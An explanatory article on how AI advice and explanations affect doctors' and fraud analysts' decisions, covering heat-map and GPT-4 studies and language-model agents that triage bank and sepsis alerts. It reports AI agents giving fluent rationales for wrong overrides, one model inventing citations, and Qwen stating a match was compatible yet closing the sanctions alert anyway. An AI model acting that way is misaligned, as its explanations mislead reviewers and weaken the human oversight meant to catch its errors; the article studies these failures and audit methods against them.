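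Senoner and colleagues expected heat maps to help people follow an AI's correct predictions and overrule its wrong ones. Radiologists followed 82.1% of correct predictions with heat maps and 72.4% without them, but they overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions with heat maps and 57.7% without them. The difference for wrong predictions is uncertain because the AI was wrong on only five of the 50 images.

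Siemens factory workers who inspected circuit boards improved in both ways with heat maps. They followed more of the correct predictions (98.6% compared with 93.5%) and overruled more of the wrong ones (96.9% compared with 86.4%). A worker who knows what a faultless board looks like can quickly see whether a highlighted part is missing. A faint shadow on a lung is much harder to check, which may be why the radiologists gained less.

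*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

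In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations by giving 101 radiologists 20 cases with scans. Some radiologists worked alone. Others received advice from GPT-4, an older language model, which gave either a diagnosis, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

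Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). When GPT-4 was wrong, about 30% of those who saw the reasoning still gave its answer, a similar share to those who saw only the diagnosis. Among those who saw a list of five possible diagnoses, 63% to 80% gave the wrong answer at the top of the list. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options may look like a complete set and discourage doctors from thinking of others.

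Part of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so the groups did not see the same diagnoses. The advantage remained after one statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which the advice was equally right or wrong in every format. That comparison uses fewer cases and could miss a real benefit. The result is promising, but one experiment with four wrong diagnoses in the step-by-step format is not enough to conclude that written reasoning protects doctors from errors.

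Some positive results don't show how explanations affect people's responses to incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only cases in which the advice was correct. In such a test, anything that makes people agree with the advice more often will improve their accuracy, even an explanation that contains no useful information.

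### When more agreement helps and when it harms

Suppose doctors who see no explanations agree with 80% of an AI's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and an explanation raises both rates by 10 percentage points. Each question has only two possible answers, such as lesion or no lesion, so a doctor who rejects a wrong answer is right.

| AI accuracy | Doctors' accuracy without explanations | With explanations | Change, in points |
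|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 86% | +8 |
| 70% | 74% | 78% | +4 |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 40% | 68% | 66% | −2 |
| 20% | 64% | 58% | −6 |

Write *a* for the AI's accuracy and *d* for the rise in agreement. The extra agreement gains *d* × *a* on the cases where the AI is right and loses *d* × (1 − *a*) where it is wrong, so:

change in accuracy = *d* × (2*a* − 1)

The explanation helps if the AI is right more than half the time, even though doctors can't use it to tell right advice from wrong. This could account for much of the benefit in the experiments above, because the advice was right on 75% of the ChestAId cases and 90% of the X-rays in Senoner and colleagues' test.

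In a queue of alerts, by contrast, the reviewer sees only the cases that the model has flagged, so the relevant accuracy is the PPV. At a PPV of 20%, typical of the better sepsis models, the same explanation would lower accuracy by 6 points. The extra agreement would then do more good than harm only if a miss were more than four times as harmful as confirming a false alarm. Results from experiments in which the AI is usually right therefore don't apply directly to alerts that are usually wrong.

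An explanation can also improve decisions on average while harming some patients. Suppose the AI is right for 90% of 1,000 patients but for only 30% of the 100 of them who are over 80. The explanation then leads to about 84 more correct decisions among the younger patients and 4 fewer among the older ones. A hospital that looked only at the total would see a gain of 80 and might never notice that the older patients were worse off.

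The threshold is lower when there are more than two possible diagnoses, because a doctor who rejects wrong advice may still choose a wrong diagnosis. If doctors who reject wrong advice choose the correct diagnosis 60% of the time, the explanation helps when the AI's accuracy is above 37.5%.

### Deciding before seeing the AI

Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, advises trainees to interpret each image themselves before they open the AI's output. He says this protection takes the least effort of any available, but cites no trial of it. The ChestAId physicians looked at each X-ray before they saw any advice, yet when the advice was wrong they still got only about a quarter of the cases right. However, they did not have to write down a diagnosis first, and a recorded answer may be harder to abandon than an impression.

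Deciding first could also make doctors too reluctant to change their minds. Spitzer and colleagues mention earlier research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if doctors got them before forming a hypothesis, but helped little afterwards. By the formula above, if deciding first lowers agreement by 10 points whether the AI is right or wrong, doctors using a 90% accurate AI will lose 8 points of accuracy. The method is useful only if it makes people reject more wrong advice without rejecting much of the right advice.

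Recording a first answer should add little time. If it takes five seconds, 1,000 mammograms need an extra 83 minutes. If 6 of the 1,000 women have cancer, the software misses a fifth of the cancers, and deciding first prevents the whole 32-point fall in sensitivity that Taib and colleagues measured, readers would find about 0.4 more cancers, with under four hours of extra work for each. If the benefit were only a tenth as large, each additional cancer would take about 36 hours to find, close to the 38 hours it takes with an ordinary second reading.

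Readers also need time to reconsider when they disagree with the AI. The ChestAId physicians spent roughly 20 seconds per case on the advice. At that rate, reconsidering every case would add more than five hours per 1,000 cases. Reconsidering only the disagreements would add 50 minutes if they made up 15% of cases.

The German safety net takes even less time, because readers see its alerts on only a few mammograms. The extra time spent on those mammograms averages about 0.6 seconds per woman in the AI group. But the safety net does nothing to stop readers from relying too much on the same software's "normal" tags, which appear before anyone has read the images.

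Other remedies take less time but have weaker support. Thomas Dratsch, who led the mammogram experiment with false suggestions, told RSNA that it could help to show the probability of each output, teach users how the system reasons and make sure they feel accountable for their decisions. A probability can warn a doctor only if it tends to be lower when the AI is wrong. The ChestAId experiment used random confidence figures between 65% and 94%, so it could not test whether such warnings help.

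Software makers could also lower the threshold for marking an area, so that fewer cancers go unmarked. The researchers who ran the eye-tracking experiment favour fewer misses because readers seem able to dismiss false marks. But the median reading time in their experiment was 25 seconds for cases without marks and 34 seconds for cases with four or more, according to AuntMinnie. If the marks caused the difference, adding four to every case would add two and a half hours of reading time per 1,000 mammograms. The extra marks would also lower the PPV of each mark and could contribute to alert fatigue.

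Pesapane also recommends writing a one-line note each time the doctor and the AI disagree. At 15 seconds a note and ten disagreements a day, this takes two and a half minutes a day. Once the true diagnoses are known, the department could use the notes to see how often its doctors were right to overrule the software, and for which patients.

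## Language models that investigate alerts before a person does

In 2026 several banks began using language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, to investigate alerts before an analyst opens them. The model works as an agent, which means it can call tools, such as a database search, and use each result to choose what to look up next. It gathers records on the alert, writes a rationale, and recommends closing or escalating the alert.

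Unlike a feature attribution, an agent can look up information the classifier never had, such as notes from a phone call. But it can also write a fluent rationale for a wrong verdict.

### One investigation, step by step

*FIA Framework* (Shuster, Zloof and colleagues, 2025) divides a card-fraud investigation among five agents that run on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. The alert might, for example, concern a payment 500 miles from the cardholder's home. Another version of the paper calls the system FAA.

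1. The orchestrator, which plans the investigation, decides to check where the cardholder has used the card over the past week.
2. The coding agent writes a short program that fetches those payments and plots them on a map. If the program fails, the agent uses the error message to correct it.
3. The vision agent examines the map and finds two clusters, one near the cardholder's home and one near the suspicious payment.
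4. The orchestrator judges whether another check could change its assessment. Here it starts a new round to look more closely at both places.
5. When the orchestrator stops, the report agent writes up every step and then selects the most important evidence for the analyst.
6. The detective agent labels the payment fraudulent or legitimate, using only the report.

Shuster and colleagues tested the system on 250 fraudulent and 250 legitimate payments from each of two synthetic datasets. The published rates imply that it missed 4 frauds and wrongly flagged 6 legitimate payments in one dataset, and missed 2 and wrongly flagged 3 in the other. But the researchers drew the legitimate payments at random, so most were probably much easier to clear than legitimate payments that raise alerts.

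In a second test, closer to real use, the agents investigated only the 1,500 payments, out of about half a million, on which an existing fraud model was least certain. Sensitivity across all the payments rose from 68.0% to 74.3% in one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% in the other, and false alarms fell. This is a large gain for so few investigations, but the frauds were simulated and may be easier to find than real ones.

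Shuster and colleagues had no fraud expert on the team, so they used two other language models to rate the quality of the evidence. Both models rated all of it as relevant and consistent with the rest of the report. No analyst used the reports to decide a case.

### Checking that the evidence exists

An agent can cite a record that does not exist or copy an amount wrongly. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system for money-laundering alerts that is built to prevent these errors. It retrieves a small set of numbered documents, including the bank's policies, the customer's profile and the transactions, and the language model may cite only these. A separate program checks that each citation exists and that amounts and dates match, and sends errors back for correction.

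The system then removes a key piece of evidence and runs the model again. For example, if the model recommended escalating the café's account because of nine cash deposits, its rationale should change when the file no longer includes them.

| Method | PPV of escalations | Sensitivity | Citations that exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional model (decision trees) | 42% | 66% | – |
| Language model alone | 31% | 60% | 62% |
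| With retrieved documents | 49% | 73% | 96% |
| With documents and removal tests | 53% | 75% | 98% |

The language model alone did worse than the conventional model, and it invented more than a third of its citations. Adding retrieval fixed most of this. But even the full system failed to adjust properly in about a quarter of the tests that removed key evidence, so a real citation does not show that the verdict depended on the cited evidence. Torres and colleagues used synthetic data, did not name their language models, gave no confidence intervals and had no human reviewers.

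### An agent that did worse than its classifier

Sharma compared an agent with the classifier it was supposed to improve on, using data from PaySim, a simulation of mobile-money payments. Sharma selected 60 payments with classifier scores between 0.2 and 0.8, half of them fraudulent, and gave each to the agent, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a model Meta released in December 2024.

The agent had four tools, which returned the payment's details, the classifier's score with its five largest SHAP values, the links between the accounts involved, and the payment's distance from known fraudulent and legitimate examples. The agent could answer "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", and had to give a reason.

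The agent was right in 39 of the 60 cases. A rule that labelled a payment as fraud whenever the classifier's score was at least 0.5 was right in 43. The agent overrode the classifier eight times and was wrong in six of those cases, giving a coherent rationale each time. It never chose to escalate a case.

One of the six was a fraudulent withdrawal of 411,566.70, larger than about 94% of payments of its type. The receiving account had started with a balance of zero and received money from nine different senders. The classifier scored the payment 0.677. The agent wrote that this score was "the strongest piece of evidence" and that the nine senders were possibly suspicious. It still concluded that the payment was not fraud, because the nearest legitimate example was 0.014 away and the nearest fraudulent one 0.072.

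In all eight overrides, the classifier's score indicated fraud, but the agent cleared the payment because it was closer to a legitimate example than to a fraudulent one. The comparison may have been biased toward clearing payments. If the agent searched many more legitimate examples than fraudulent ones, the nearest legitimate example would tend to be closer to almost any payment, including a fraudulent one.

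With only eight disagreements, a split at least as uneven as six to two would occur by chance about 29% of the time, so the experiment does not show that the agent was worse. In the experiment, the rationale did not help distinguish good overrides from bad ones. Sharma also tested only one model with one set of instructions, and no analysts took part.

Sharma tried a rule that sent a case to a person when the agent disagreed with the classifier and the classifier's score was at most 0.35 or at least 0.65. The rule picked out two of the 60 cases, and the agent was wrong on both. But Sharma designed the rule after seeing these cases, so it needs to be tested on new ones.

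The agent was unlikely to beat the classifier by much, because its tools mostly rearranged information the classifier already had, as feature attributions do.

### A hospital system that reads the notes

A language model adds more when it reads something the classifier can't. COMPOSER, the sepsis model from San Diego, uses structured data such as vital signs and test results, but not doctors' written notes. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) added a language model to it in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*.

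If COMPOSER's score is 0.75 or higher, the system raises an alert as before. If the score is between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it. A separate calculation then ranks the possible diagnoses. The system raises an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the notes suggest a bacterial infection.

The new system went live in two emergency departments in May 2024. Over the first six weeks, its PPV was 58.2%, compared with 25.1% for COMPOSER alone on the same patients, and both had a sensitivity of 70.8%. These rates imply about 51 false alerts for every 100 patients with sepsis, compared with about 211 for COMPOSER alone. The study covered 754 visits, 139 of them with sepsis, and did not measure whether patients did better.

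The language model did poorly when it had to identify sepsis from the notes alone, with a sensitivity of 34.4% and a PPV of 35.1% in an earlier set of patients. The gain therefore came from combining two sources of evidence and giving the language model a narrow task instead of the final decision.

### Newer models on sanctions alerts

The sepsis system used Mixtral 8x7B, which is even older than Sharma's Llama model. Language models have improved quickly since then, so a current one might well avoid the mistake about distances. In *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, Huyut (2026) tested three much newer models that are small enough for a bank to run on its own computers.

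Banks must check customers against government sanctions lists, and a name similar to a listed one raises an alert. A first-level analyst closes the alert if the customer's date of birth clearly conflicts with the listed one or if the names are actually different. Huyut created 12,200 artificial customers, including 1,200 based on people from the British and EU lists, with realistic changes to their names or dates of birth. The language models followed a written policy, as did a simple rule that compared dates but could not judge names.

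| Method | Innocent customers escalated, per 1,000 screened | Listed people wrongly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Date rule | 24.4 | 0 of 1,097 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 16.9 | 21 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 7.0 | 24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.6 | 17 |

The counts in the last column leave out 21 customers to whom Huyut had mistakenly given the wrong kind of date. The models passed a safety test that Huyut had specified in advance, but only when those customers were included.

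Gemma cut the number of innocent customers sent to the second level of review by 98%, which would save a bank a great deal of work. But it also cleared 17 of 1,097 listed people, or about one in 65, and clearing a listed person breaches sanctions law.

Most of DeepSeek's errors came from treating small date differences as conflicts, despite a policy against it. Most of Gemma's came from mistaking variants of a name for different names. In 17 of its 24 errors, Qwen correctly described the name and date as compatible but closed the alert anyway, so an analyst who read only the reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

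A simple program could catch Qwen's contradictions by comparing each assessment with the decision. Huyut suggests using a fixed rule for dates and asking the model only about names, but has not tested this. Larger models, or the same models with step-by-step reasoning switched on, might make fewer errors.

### What a written explanation does to the reader

If an analyst still makes the final decision, the agent's explanation matters as well as its verdict. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how such explanations affected 320 people recruited online. Each person judged 20 cases, either whether someone earned above a certain income or whether a pupil would pass a class.

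All participants saw the facts of the case and a prediction from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, and participants could answer only when it was complete.

People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave a neutral explanation than when it gave only a prediction, but their accuracy did not detectably improve. They followed more of both its right and its wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly increase agreement, and people took longer to answer after reading them.

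A small benefit could still have gone unnoticed. GPT-4o was correct about 70% of the time. If an explanation made people agree 5 percentage points more often with both its correct and incorrect predictions, their accuracy would rise by only 2 points, according to the formula in the previous section.

The participants were not fraud analysts, and they learned after each case whether they had been right, which analysts rarely do. Marusich and colleagues would not expect very different results with more recent models, because the new explanations they generated with those models were similar to the originals. Better models might still help by being right more often.

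### What banks report

Agents could save analysts much of the time they spend gathering data. FIS, a banking software company, cites an estimate that this takes up 40% to 60% of an investigation, according to The Paypers' *FIS AML agent built with Anthropic reaches US banks* (2026). Agents can also write every report to the same structure and link each statement to its source. McKinsey, which advises banks on such projects, reports that banks using agents have cut human processing time by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. McKinsey also reports that the agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when checked against a list, but a complete report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

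Amalgamated Bank, which helped design the FIS agent and is now deploying it, expects much larger savings, with first-level reviews taking over 90% less time and second-level investigations about 98% less. Removing all the data gathering would not be enough to achieve these savings. A 98% cut would reduce a five-hour investigation to six minutes, which is enough time for an analyst to read the agent's report but not to check much of it.

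FIS requires an analyst to confirm before any case closes. The Paypers' *Genpact launches banking analyst suite for AML reviews* describes a similar product that needs an analyst's approval before the bank takes regulated action. The Australian company AMP is among the first to use it. An analyst's approval protects customers only if the analyst has the time and the records to disagree with the agent. Otherwise the analyst is only checking whether the agent's explanation makes sense, and the explanations in Sharma's six wrong overrides made sense too.

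The British bank Starling seems to have gone further. Its agent investigates a money-laundering alert and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers' *Starling Bank deploys AI agent for AML alerts* (2026). Starling has not disclosed how many of these decisions people review, or how many false alerts it had before using the agent. Fast decisions are useful when money is moving, but without error rates, nobody outside the bank can tell how many launderers the agent misses.

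An agent that closes alerts by itself can also make the same mistake on every similar alert, whereas analysts usually differ in what they miss. Any classifier trained on the agent's closures can then learn that mistake.

### Auditing the alerts that an agent closes

Checking escalated alerts shows how many are false, but reviewers can find what the agent missed only by checking a sample of the alerts it closed. Huyut therefore recommends drawing review samples from closed alerts.

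Suppose an agent closes 10,000 money-laundering alerts a month and escalates others that lead to 400 reports. Investigators re-examine a random sample of 300 closed alerts and find 3 that deserved a report. The best estimate is that the agent wrongly closed 1% of the 10,000, or 100 alerts. Its sensitivity would then be 400 out of 500, or 80%.

Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to 290 wrongly closed alerts, so sensitivity could be from 58% to 95%. Even if the investigators had found no cases, the agent could be missing about 100 a month. After five months with similar results, they would have checked 1,500 alerts and could narrow the sensitivity range to 71% to 88%.

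At 50 minutes per alert, the rough average worked out earlier for American banks, 300 reviews would take 250 hours a month, and reviewing all 10,000 alerts would take more than 8,000 hours.

The bank can find more errors with the same number of checks by checking suspicious closures at a higher rate. Suppose the agent overrode the classifier in 500 of the 10,000 closures, and those 500 include 60 of the 100 missed cases. Checking 150 of the overrides and 150 of the other closures would find about 19 missed cases on average, compared with 3 if all 300 were chosen at random. To estimate the total number of missed cases, the bank has to count each one found among the overrides as about 3 and each one found among the other closures as about 63. It still has to check some of the other closures, because the agent and the classifier may both miss the same cases.

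The investigators should not see the agent's verdict or rationale until they have recorded their own. They will still make mistakes. If they wrongly flag 5% of harmless alerts, a sample of 300 will produce about 15 false findings along with the 3 real ones, so a senior colleague needs to confirm each finding. They may also miss some of the rare true cases, and the bank can measure how often by adding old alerts with known outcomes to the sample. If the investigators catch only 70% of the true cases among those old alerts, the bank should raise its estimate of wrongly closed alerts from 100 to about 143.

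The bank should start a new estimate whenever it changes the language model or its instructions, since Huyut's three models failed in different ways under the same policy. An audit of closed alerts will miss anyone who never triggered an alert. In Huyut's test, ordinary name matching found only 69% of listed people whose Arabic names had Turkish spellings, so the other 31% never reached the agent.
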